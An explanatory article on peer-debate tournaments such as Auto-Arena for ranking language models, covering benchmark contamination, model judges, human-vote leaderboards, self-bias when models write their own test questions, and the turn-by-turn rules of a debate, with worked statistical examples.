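# Peer-debate tournaments for evaluating language models

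## What a peer-debate tournament is and what it is meant to fix

A peer-debate tournament ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them argue in pairs while other models judge. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest published design. One of its debates opened with the question of how many different ways the letters of LETTER can be arranged. The answer is 180, because six letters can be ordered in 720 ways, but swapping the two Es or the two Ts changes nothing, so the total is divided by four. Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, answered first and got it wrong because it miscounted the repeated letters and made errors with factorials. Its opponent, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, pointed out both mistakes and asked it to do the same calculation for BANANA. Yi-34B-Chat got its factorials wrong again.

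The contestants are the models being ranked. Another model, the examiner, writes the seed question that opens each debate. Claude 3 Haiku took a criticise action when it pointed out the mistakes, and a raise action when it asked a follow-up question about BANANA, aimed at a weakness in its opponent's answer. After three rounds, a judge committee of several more models reads the whole exchange and votes on a winner.

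Debates are meant to reveal differences between models that look equally good when they answer a single question. Zhao and colleagues describe a debate about an infinite series in which Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both opened with correct answers. Judges called it a tie when they saw only those answers, but after seeing the rest of the debate they preferred GPT-4 Turbo, which had explained the theory behind its answer more fully. This is a single hand-picked example, and preferring a fuller explanation is partly a matter of taste. Whether debates are worth the extra effort in general depends on the flaws of older, simpler ways of comparing models.

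### Fixed questions with known answers

The most familiar method of evaluating a language model works like a school exam. Researchers collect questions, often multiple choice, write down the right answers and count how many the model gets. MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, is a widely used example. Such tests are cheap and anyone can reproduce the results, as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges before criticising them.

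Benchmark questions tend to end up on the web, and so in the text that companies use to train their models. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. Zhao and colleagues searched the web for 100 MMLU questions and found matching passages for 42, though this doesn't show that any particular model trained on them. Training on test questions can raise a model's score substantially. In *KIEval*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) deliberately added the test questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, to the training data of a small open model, Llama 2 7B. It then answered 76.8% of them correctly, against 52.8% for a copy that had not been trained on them.

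*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) compared models' scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with their scores on slightly modified versions of the same problems. Versions of a model called OLMoE that had trained on the test questions averaged 69% on the originals and 12% on the modified problems. Versions not trained on them scored 8% and 5%, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from memorization. Screening for contamination is also unreliable. Yu and colleagues tried two statistical detectors, which worked when the leak happened during pre-training (the first, bulk stage of training) but failed when it happened during later fine-tuning.

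Tests can also stop being useful without any cheating. A test is saturated once the leading models all score close to full marks, because it can no longer distinguish between them. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) found this problem in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, where GPT-4 marked answers to open-ended questions. ChatGPT earned full marks on 99.3% of the questions and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 96.5%. Yet when GPT-4 compared their answers side by side, ChatGPT beat Vicuna 68% of the time.

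That 68% is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side, so 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses give a win rate of 60%.

The last weakness is that an answer key needs questions with one right answer, and much of what people ask a chatbot has none. Short answers can also hide differences between models. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B had similar average accuracies across five standard tests, 72.1% and 70.2%, but scored 92.1 and 81.1 out of 100 when they had to hold a conversation about the same material.

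### Fixed questions graded by a model

Researchers began using the model-as-judge method to score open-ended answers cheaply. A strong model reads an answer and grades it, or reads two and picks the better one. MT-Bench does this with 80 questions and GPT-4 as the judge.

Open-ended benchmarks such as MT-Bench avoid the limits of closed answers, but they are still vulnerable to contamination. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just 80 samples built from MT-Bench questions and GPT-4's answers to them. Its MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75, while its accuracy on ARC-Challenge did not change.

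Relying on a single grader also makes the result depend on that grader's knowledge and preferences. In a check by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on about 85% of paired comparisons. But when it marked another model's answers to factual questions, 18 of 100 judgments were wrong, mainly, they thought, because GPT-4 lacked knowledge about the questions. To test whether style affects its judgments, they had ChatGPT rephrase answers by Vicuna-13B, and human annotators picked out 100 where the quality had stayed the same. GPT-4 still favoured ChatGPT's wording. Other graders had different preferences, which is the main argument for using several.

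### Human votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a project of several universities and is now called Arena, ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one answer is better, that they are tied, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses the votes to compute Bradley-Terry ratings, which are scaled so that the gap between two models' ratings gives the chance of one beating the other.

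Nobody has to write a test or define a right answer, and the questions are always new. The votes are also decent evidence. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of contests while checking the facts. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%.

A ranking built on comparing answers should also stay reliable for longer than one built on marking them one by one, because voters' standards seem to change more than their preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

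Zhao and colleagues object that human voting takes a lot of effort, that new models are slow to gather votes, and that the queries are mostly simple, single-round and in English. These objections were fair in January 2024, when the site had about 240,000 votes, or some 8,000 per model, and was collecting one to two thousand a day. A new model would have needed all the site's votes for four to eight days to catch up. Conversations were 77% English and averaged 1.3 turns, with prompts of about 95 tokens (words or pieces of words).

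The objection is now dated. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, reported that only slightly more than half of recent conversations were in English and that about a third of prompts counted as hard. Arena's *$100M in eight months*, a company post from June 2026, reports a total of more than 82 million votes. Speed is probably no longer much of a problem for a well-known model on the public site, but it still is for anyone who wants to rank private models, or to rank models on a subject or in a language that few visitors bring up. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), among others, also criticizes the ranking itself.

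### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Designers of automatic methods often treat Arena's ranking as the thing to reproduce, and report how close they come as a Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings put the same models in the same order, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the other upside down. To compute it, take each model's difference in rank, d, square it, and add up the squares. With n models and no ties,

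ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Suppose human voters and a tournament rank five models like this:

| Model | Rank by votes | Rank in tournament | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, and n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Each swap of neighbours lowered ρ by 0.1, so with few models, small changes in the ranking can shift ρ sharply. ρ also ignores differences in strength, so swapping two nearly equal neighbours lowers it as much as swapping two that are far apart in strength.

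Zhao and colleagues report a correlation with Arena of 0.917 for nine models and 0.921 for fifteen. With nine models, 0.917 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 10, which would happen, for example, if two models two places apart swapped positions and a separate pair of neighbours did the same. The agreement is close, but it covers few models.

### How models came to write the questions

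If fixed questions leak, one remedy is to write new ones for each test, and using a language model is the cheapest way to do that. Bai and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a design they called Language-Model-as-an-Examiner. GPT-4 wrote ten questions in each of 1,000 subject areas and then graded the answers of eight models.

GPT-4 could also ask follow-up questions, which it put only to models that had answered the first question perfectly. Flan-T5, an older model, correctly named silicon as the main material of semiconductor devices. Asked what silicon's advantages were, it replied that silicon is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element on Earth, which is false and wouldn't answer the question even if it were true. LLaMA-65B got only 53% of its follow-ups right, while ChatGPT got all of them right.

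The same researchers worried about relying on a single examiner, so they tried what they called peer-examination, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Vicuna-13B and Google's Bard each wrote 100 questions and graded the other three models' answers. Claude gave each of the other models full marks on 41% or 42% of answers, while the other examiners gave full marks on at least 92%. Either Claude was stricter or its questions were harder, and in both cases a model's raw mark depended heavily on which model examined it.

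A year later, KIEval extended the follow-up question into a conversation. One model, the "interactor", starts with a question from an existing test and questions the model being tested for up to five rounds, basing each new question on the conversation so far. A separate evaluator scores every reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and can end the conversation early if the replies become too poor to continue. Round i of n has weight e^(−i/n), so earlier rounds count for more, and the last of five rounds counts a little under half as much as the first.

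Yu and colleagues tested their deliberately contaminated Llama model this way. The copy that had reached 76.8% on ARC-Challenge by training on the test scored 51.2 in conversation, below the clean copy's 66.3. Its memorised answers didn't help after the opening question. But memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because contaminated models also tended to drift off topic and repeat themselves, so the training had probably damaged their ability to converse as well.

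In KIEval, a separate model questions the one being evaluated. Auto-Arena uses an examiner to write the seed question but has the contestants write the follow-ups. Each contestant answers, criticises and asks questions within one exchange, and is judged on all three. Contestants had already written questions in peer-examination, but Auto-Arena was new in having them do so during a contest, in response to a particular opponent's answer. A model can therefore win partly by asking good questions, which an organiser may or may not want to reward.

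### Other things called debate

Researchers also have models debate to improve an answer. Several models propose solutions, criticise one another's and then revise their own. Zhao and colleagues cite 2023 work by Yilun Du and colleagues that used this method to improve reasoning. Only the final answer matters in these debates, not which model won.

A different line of work uses debate to help a person supervise a model that knows more than they do. The person may be unable to check an answer directly but still able to follow an argument about it between two strong models. Often each model is told which answer to defend, a format called assigned-side debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that weaker models could supervise stronger ones by judging debates between them. The method works only if the judge ends up believing the correct answer, however skilled the debater defending the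 wrong one.

A peer-debate tournament is meant to measure the debaters themselves. Nobody assigns them sides, and they may agree about the seed question from the start. A debate can serve this purpose even if both debaters get the answer wrong, provided that the better model wins.

### What an organiser has to decide

Someone has to write the seed questions, and a model that both writes questions and competes may have an advantage on its own questions, which is one form of self-bias. The organiser also has to set rules, such as who speaks when, for how long, and what each side can see. In subjects like mathematics, models can skip the debate and hold problem duels, in which they set each other problems whose answers can be checked. Otherwise someone must judge, and using a committee reduces the effect of any one judge's bias without necessarily removing it.

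Tournaments are also expensive to run. Nine contestants make 36 possible pairs and fifteen make 105, and each pair needs many debates, so the organiser has to choose which pairs meet and how to turn the results into ratings. The resulting ranking still needs to be tested against evidence from outside the tournament.

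## Deciding who writes the questions

Each seed question sets the topic of a whole debate, so whoever writes the questions strongly influences what the tournament measures. If one model writes them all, any subject it omits goes untested, and nothing offsets its biases in wording and difficulty. If the writer also competes, as the examiner does in Auto-Arena, its questions may favor itself, and might also favor closely related models, such as an older one from the same company.

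### What Auto-Arena tells its examiner

Any capable model can serve as examiner in Auto-Arena. The examiner is prompted to write a batch of questions in one of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (finding information in a supplied passage), reasoning, maths, coding, science and technology, and humanities and social science. The questions should be as varied as possible, hard enough to need in-depth understanding, and ones that real users might ask. The examiner also sees one example per category, such as finding the area of a triangle from the coordinates of its corners for maths.

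Zhao and colleagues print the first two questions the examiner wrote in each category. In one, the model must work out how much longer a cube's sides become if its volume triples. In another, it must play a nineteenth-century British detective investigating a disappearance in London. The questions are sensible but rather conventional, and the maths ones could come from a calculus textbook. Zhao and colleagues checked by hand that the maths, reasoning and coding questions they used had solutions.

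Some newly written questions closely resemble text already online. Zhao and colleagues ran the same web search on MMLU's questions and 100 of the examiner's. They found word-for-word matches for only 2% of the examiner's questions, far fewer than for MMLU's, but a looser test that also catches rephrasings flagged 28%, against 41% for MMLU. Another examiner trained on much the same web would probably write similar questions.

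Auto-Arena has three safeguards against an examiner favouring itself. The examiner isn't told in its prompt that it will compete. It also isn't asked for questions it can solve, a request that Zhao and colleagues saw as a flaw in the earlier design by Bai and colleagues. And the contestants write most of the questions in a debate, through the raise action. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on why models do better on their own questions.

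### Every model ranks itself first

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google researchers, measured this advantage using translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each created a benchmark by writing 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded the translations of it from 1 to 6.

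For each text, the researchers turned the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, then averaged the ranks. They define a model's self-bias as its average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. A negative number means the model ranks itself better than its peers rank it.

| Model being ranked | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
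| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude's self-bias, for example, is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. (The average ranks are all below 2, apparently because tied models share the better rank.) Each model came first on its own benchmark, and Claude came last on both of the others, so choosing any one of the three to run the whole evaluation would have made that model the winner. When the languages are considered separately, every model showed self-bias in every language except Gemini in Kurdish.

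These models both wrote the texts and graded the translations, but a tournament can give these jobs to different models. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, Xu and colleagues replaced the graders with MetricX-QE, a program for scoring translations. Self-bias shrank to −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.093 for Claude. Writing the texts therefore accounted for about half of Gemini's self-bias, four-fifths of GPT-4.1's and a sixth of Claude's.

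They also isolated the grading by having the models grade translations of texts written by people, which gave −0.302, −0.443 and −0.303. These texts were different, so the two sets of figures can't simply be added. GPT-4.1's bias from grading alone is larger than its bias from doing both jobs. Still, both jobs produce self-bias, and outside judges would remove only part of it.

### Why the examiner's instructions aren't enough

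Part of the advantage came from models avoiding texts that they couldn't translate. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference English translation alongside its text. When Gemini wrote only the Bemba text, its translations had an average MetricX-QE error score of 8.49, compared with 2.73 when it also wrote the reference. The effect was much smaller for the other two models. This supports Zhao and colleagues' decision not to ask the examiner for questions it can solve.

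But removing the reference translation didn't remove the self-bias. For Bemba, the bias shrank from −0.591 to −0.515 for Gemini, but grew from −0.202 to −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.617 to −0.763 for Claude. The prompt described the task as writing a translation exercise and didn't tell the models that anyone would rank them. A model can evidently favour itself without being told that it is competing and without checking that it can answer its own questions, so Auto-Arena's first two safeguards leave much of the problem in place.

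Xu and colleagues attribute the rest to each model's writing style. Texts by the same model, even on different topics, resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts broke down into repetition, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's texts repeated the Aymara word *lurawinak* dozens of times, and Gemini translated the repetition as "carrying out various other activities". Gemini repaired its own broken texts in this way slightly more often than the other models did.

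More varied texts reduce self-bias. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers picked the 50 least similar to the rest and the 50 most similar, again using MetricX-QE for the scoring. Self-bias was −0.170 on Gemini's varied texts and −0.240 on its repetitive ones, compared with −0.195 and −0.296 for GPT-4.1 and 0.045 and −0.205 for Claude. An organiser can generate four times as many questions as the tournament needs and keep the most varied quarter.

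Most tournaments will run in English, where self-bias looks much smaller. When the same models wrote and graded open-ended chatbot questions in English, self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude. GPT-4.1's was −0.205, but its benchmark also ranked the other two models better than their peers did, by 0.12 and 0.11, so probably only part of this was favouritism. With questions in Bemba, the figures were −0.385 for Gemini, −0.180 for Claude and −0.218 for GPT-4.1. Self-bias may therefore be a fairly small risk in an English tournament with a single examiner, but it is a much larger one in a language like Bemba.

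All these figures treat the other models' opinions as correct, but those models might be wrong. *Play Favorites* (2025) similarly warns that a judge that scores its own answers higher than others' can appear biased when its answers are simply better. MetricX-QE partly addresses this problem for test writing, since it belongs to none of the three model families. A test written by people would be another reference point.

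### Wrong answers, familiar topics and familiar wording

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in maths and language understanding, and compared the results with those from two tests written by people, MATH and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU). Since some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models. A model's self-bias is this relative score on its own test minus that on the human-written one.

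Self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding, so a model that was exactly average on the human-written maths test would score about 10% above average on a maths test it had written.

Yuan and colleagues examined three possible causes by changing one part of the test at a time. To measure the effect of errors in the answer key, they kept the human questions but had the model write the answers. For topic choice, they used the model's questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them in place of a person. For style, they kept the human questions and answers but had the model reword the questions.

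| Cause | Maths | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Choice of topic | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

Each share is a proportion of the three effects added together. That sum is larger than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in maths), so the causes probably overlap. They still rank in the same order in both subjects, and wrong answers have by far the largest effect.

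A model that makes a mistake when it writes the answer key is likely to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and be marked correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A picks the first 80% of the time while model B picks it 40% of the time. If A both writes the key and takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For B, the probability is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If one writes the key and the other takes the test, their answers match with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Each model therefore scores higher against its own key than against the other's, whichever answer is right.

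Yuan and colleagues prove that this holds on average for any number of models. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y, and let T be the number of models. Then

E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

E₁ is the average score when each model writes its own key, and E₂ is the average over every combination of key-writer and test-taker, including a model paired with itself. The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer the same way. In the example, E₁ is 0.60 and E₂ is 0.52.

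This is mostly good news for peer debates, because a seed question comes without an answer key. Auto-Arena uses reference answers for maths, coding and reasoning, but one of the judges writes them, and contestants don't judge their own debates. The remaining causes of self-bias are topic and style, which together account for about 0.045 in maths and 0.014 in language understanding. If contestants write both the problems and the answers, the largest cause of self-bias returns unless someone or something outside the contest checks the answers.

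The human-written tests weren't a perfect reference either. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had trained on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Training on a test makes a model look stronger on it relative to the others, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for individual models.

### From one examiner to many

The simplest arrangement is a single examiner, preferably one that isn't competing. This can work well if the examiner is much stronger than the contestants. When Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 run benchmarks in Bemba for three weaker open models, all three examiners put Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen 3 last, although they disagreed about one another. An organiser who wants to rank the strongest models has no stronger model to use as the examiner.

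A second option is to pool questions from several examiners. Yuan and colleagues tested a version of this called Silencer. The models first share their lists of topics and reword one another's questions. Each then receives the others' answers before settling its answer key. Finally, Silencer combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test.

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, Silencer cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on the human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. (This is a Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not only the order of the models.)

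Most of the reduction in self-bias came from pooling the questions. In maths, sharing topics, wording and answers lowered it from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling with equal weights then lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.014. Over the same three steps, the correlation with the human test rose from 0.786 to 0.837, then to 0.922 and 0.939.

Pooling questions from several writers reduces self-bias largely by dilution. With three writers, a model's own questions make up a third of the test, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033. With seven, it should fall to about 0.014. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 and 0.008 with equal weights. Adjusting the weights helps less when there are few writers. The weights' correlation with the writers' actual self-bias was 0.95 with seven writers but only 0.45 with three, so someone with three writers may as well weight them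 equally.

Pooling questions from several examiners requires very little extra computation in a debate tournament. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the examiner produces about 38 tokens per question, out of some 4,300 that all the models together produce in a debate. Five examiners sharing the work would write the same total number of questions as one, with only a few more requests.

Going further and never letting a model answer its own questions can backfire when examiners differ in strictness. Bai and colleagues used this rule in their peer-examination, so Claude, the strictest of the four examiners, graded every model except itself. On average, Claude got full marks on 98.0% of its answers, while the other three models got full marks on between 77.3% and 79.6%. After Bai and colleagues rescaled each examiner's marks so that its top score was 100, Claude's average was 99.7 and the others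 ranged from 97.8 to 99.3, which suggests that nearly all of Claude's original lead came from not being graded by the strictest examiner. Debates mostly avoid this problem because both contestants answer the same seed question.

A third approach, used in Auto-Arena, is to split the writing between an examiner and the contestants. The examiner writes one question in five, and each contestant writes two follow-ups. This decentralises the writing, as Zhao and colleagues argue, but the examiner's choice of topic still shapes all five questions, because contestants are instructed to aim their follow-ups at variations on the opponent's previous answer or the reasons behind it.

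The last option is to have the contestants write all the questions. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, tell models that they are playing a game and will earn points both for writing valid questions and for answering questions correctly, including their own. Auto-Arena, by contrast, withholds this kind of information from the examiner. Gould and colleagues report that models can write questions that suit their own abilities, but every contestant gets the same chance to do so.

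Choosing favourable topics seems to matter little when every model can do it. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu et al., 2026) had ten models write questions for one another, with three outside models checking each question before the opponent saw it. The ranking when models chose their own topics had a correlation of 0.976 with the ranking when six subjects had equal weight, and no model moved by more than one place. But rankings differed widely between subjects. GPT-5.2 came first in humanities and social science and last in logic, so a single examiner that strongly favoured one subject could change the overall ranking.

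When contestants write all the questions, they need to be good at writing questions as well as answering them. In the main tournament, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, and it ranked last of the ten contestants as a questioner.

### What sharing the work can and can't cancel

Two equally good models, A and B, might each score 70% on their own questions and 60% on the other's. If A writes all the questions, A scores 70% and B scores 60%, a 10-point gap caused only by who wrote the questions. If each writes half, both score 65%, because each model's advantage on its own questions cancels out the other's.

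Follow-up questions have a similar but weaker effect. Suppose A writes the seed question, and each model also answers two follow-ups written by its opponent. A then answers one question of its own and two written by B, and averages 63.3%. B answers three questions written by A and averages 60%. The false gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.3, provided that all the answers count equally and A's choice of topic doesn't affect the follow-ups.

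Having models write the questions works less well when the writers resemble one another. For example, three of four equally good models might come from one family and write in a similar style. Because of that similarity, each of the three scores 70% on any question from the family and 60% on the fourth model's questions, while the fourth model scores 70% on its own questions and 60% on the family's.

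| Who writes the questions | Each family member | Outsider | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, in equal shares | 67.5% | 62.5% | 5 points |
| All four, but no model answers its own | 66.7% | 60% | 6.7 points |
| Half from the family, half from the outsider | 65% | 65% | none |

Excluding a model's own questions widens the gap, because the outsider loses the only questions that suited it, while each family member still gets questions from the other two. In a debate between a family member and the outsider, excluding both models' questions leaves only the other two family members to write them, and the gap widens further, back to the full 10 points.

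The remedy is either to share the questions equally among families instead of models, as in the last row, or to exclude each contestant's whole family and bring in unrelated examiners. Auto-Arena already bars judges from the same family as a contestant, but Zhao and colleagues describe no such rule for the examiner. Families can also be hard to identify. Vicuna-13B, for example, has different developers than ChatGPT, but they trained it on 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT.

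Silencer's weighting could increase a model family's advantage because it gives more weight to tests that agree with the pooled result. If three of four writers came from the same family, they would largely determine that result, and the fourth writer's test would look unreliable. Yuan and colleagues got good results with seven writers from several companies, but those results may not hold for a pool dominated by one family.

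Sharing the work thus cancels the advantage each model gets from its own habits, as long as all contestants write the same number of questions and their advantages are of similar size. If only five of fifteen models write the questions, each of the five keeps about a fifth of its original advantage over the other ten. Sharing also doesn't correct habits that all the writers have in common, which might include preferring tidy textbook problems to the vague, badly worded requests that people often make. To correct those, the organiser would have to add questions written by people, or at least give the models some real requests to imitate.

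### Auto-Arena's test of its own examiner

Zhao and colleagues checked whether a model had an advantage when it wrote the questions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 30 maths questions and debated each other on both sets, and a committee of five models judged the debates. GPT-4 Turbo won 80.0% of the debates on its own questions and 76.9% of those on Haiku's. Because GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, won clearly on both sets, Zhao and colleagues concluded that any self-bias was too small to prevent a correct ranking.

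The test was very small. The second figure, 76.92% before rounding, can't come from 30 debates, since 23 wins out of 30 would be 76.67%. It fits 20 wins out of 26, so perhaps four debates ended in ties or failed to finish.

The standard error of a win rate p over n debates, roughly the error to expect from chance alone, is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 7.3 points for 24 wins out of 30 and 8.3 points for 20 out of 26. The two win rates differ by 3.1 points, with a standard error of √(7.3² + 8.3²), or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −19 to +25 points, so the result is compatible with both no self-bias and a large self-bias.

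The test was weaker still because the two models were so unequal. Suppose writing the questions multiplies a model's odds of winning by 1.5. Between two equal models, the writer's win rate would rise from 50% to 60%, enough to reorder closely ranked models. GPT-4 Turbo's odds against Haiku are about 3.65 to 1, averaged over the two sets of questions. With the same self-bias, it would win about 85% of debates on its own questions and 71% on Haiku's.

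Haiku would still lose most of the debates on its own questions, so the ranking would look correct. The 14-point difference between the two win rates is a little more than one standard error, and a test of this size would fail to detect it about three times out of four. The ranking would reverse only if writing the questions multiplied Haiku's odds of winning by more than 3.65. A self-bias that large would let a model win 78% of its debates against an equally strong opponent.

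A better test would use two models of about the same strength. With roughly 95 debates on each model's questions, it would detect the self-bias in this example about four times out of five. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a debate costs $0.22 if every model is priced like GPT-4o, so the test would cost around $42. It should also cover more than maths, since style might matter more in writing or roleplay. Because exclusion rules can still let a contestant's sibling write the questions, it would be worth repeating the test with a sibling of the examiner against an equally strong model from another family.

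## Running a debate: answering, criticising and raising questions

Once the examiner has written a seed question, two contestants argue about it for three rounds. Zhao and colleagues based the format on Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one style popular in American school competitions. Each contestant is told that it is competing and that a committee will judge it. A contestant can take four actions: think in private, respond to a question, criticise the opponent's earlier answers, and raise a new question for the opponent.

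### The order of play

At the start of each debate, a random draw decides which contestant is A and which is B. They then take nine turns:

| Turn | Round | Speaker | Actions | Word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Answers the seed question | 300 |
| 2 | 1 | B | Criticises A's answer and raises a question | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | A | Answers B's question | 300 |
| 4 | 2 | B | Answers the seed question | 300 |
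| 5 | 2 | A | Criticises B's answer and raises a question | 300 |
| 6 | 2 | B | Answers A's question | 300 |
| 7 | 3 | A | Criticises B's earlier answers and raises a question | 300 |
| 8 | 3 | B | Answers, then criticises A's earlier answers and raises a question | 600 |
| 9 | 3 | A | Answers B's question | 300 |

Each contestant gives three answers, makes two criticisms and raises two questions. Two of the two contestants' six answers respond to the examiner's seed question, and the other four respond to questions that the opponent wrote.

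A speaks five times and B four, but both get 1,500 words in total. The 300-word limit rises to 400 in writing, roleplay, coding, and humanities and social science, where good answers tend to be longer. Private thinking counts towards the limit, and the software cuts off anything beyond it. Contestants seem to stay well within their allowance, as Zhao and colleagues put a contestant's average output at 1,330 tokens per debate, or about 1,000 words.

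The length limits exist because model judges tend to favour longer answers. But a strict cut-off can remove an answer's conclusion, or a question that comes after a long criticism. Counting private reasoning towards the limit is also awkward now that the strongest models often reason at length before they answer. Anyone running this format today should probably limit only the visible text and fix the amount of private reasoning separately.

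Each contestant can read everything said so far except the other's private thoughts. Taken literally, this rule gives B an advantage on the seed question. Before B answers it in turn 4, B has read A's answer, criticised it and seen A answer a follow-up, so B can avoid A's mistakes or borrow A's method. Zhao and colleagues also write that the contestants answer the seed question individually, so their software may collect both answers first. An organiser should collect both answers before either contestant sees the other's.

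Drawing the order at random spreads any remaining advantage across debates, but not perfectly evenly. Each pair debates 40 questions, so about 27% of the time one of the two models will go first in at least 24 of them. Having each model go first in exactly 20 debates balances the order without adding any debates.

### The rules for raising a question

Under the raise instruction, a contestant writes one question that its opponent could fail to answer. The question should have a short answer and build on the opponent's previous answer, by varying it or asking about the reasons behind it. It should be reasonable, and neither too specific nor repetitive. A contestant may not raise a question until it has seen an answer from its opponent.

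Most of these restrictions block an unfair way to win. Without the limit of one question, a contestant could ask ten and then criticise its opponent for not answering them all. Without the demand for a short answer, it could ask for something that can't be done in 300 words. The link to the previous answer makes it harder to switch to a subject on which the asker is strong. The rule against excessive detail excludes obscure trivia, and the rule against repetition stops a contestant from asking the same question twice. Having to wait for an answer prevents it from using a stock question.

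However, these are only requests in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues describe no check that a raised question follows them, and not following them could help a contestant win.

### From LETTER to BANANA

The debate that opened with a question about arranging the letters of LETTER shows how the actions work together. Yi-34B-Chat, as contestant A, should have divided 6! = 720 by 2! × 2! = 4, with one 2! for each repeated letter, to get 180.

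Claude 3 Haiku, as B, criticised Yi-34B-Chat's wrong answer and then raised the same question about BANANA, which has three As and two Ns. The answer is 720/(3! × 2!) = 720/12 = 60, but Yi-34B-Chat got it wrong again. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues add that the judge then chose Haiku. However, *Auto Arena of LLMs*, a blog post about the project by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, names Yi-34B-Chat as the winner. This is probably a typing error, since the post has just described Yi-34B-Chat repeating its mistake.

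A single right-or-wrong mark on LETTER would give Yi-34B-Chat zero, whether it had made a careless slip or didn't know the method. A follow-up helps tell these apart. Suppose that 80% of models know the method and slip up 10% of the time, while the other 20% don't know it and fail 90% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that a model doesn't know the method is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

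If it also gets the follow-up wrong, the chance rises to 95%. If it gets the follow-up right, the chance falls to 20%.

This calculation treats the two answers as independent, but Haiku had explained the mistakes before asking about BANANA. Failing again after a correction is even stronger evidence that a model doesn't know the method. A right answer would have been weaker evidence that the model had known the method all along, because it might have learned the method from Haiku's explanation.

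BANANA was a good follow-up. A model that wrongly halves the total once for each repeated letter would get LETTER right, because 720/2/2 is 180, but would also answer 180 for BANANA instead of 60. BETTER would have been a poor choice because it has the same pattern of repeated letters as LETTER. The answer is again 180, so a contestant could copy it from its opponent's criticism.

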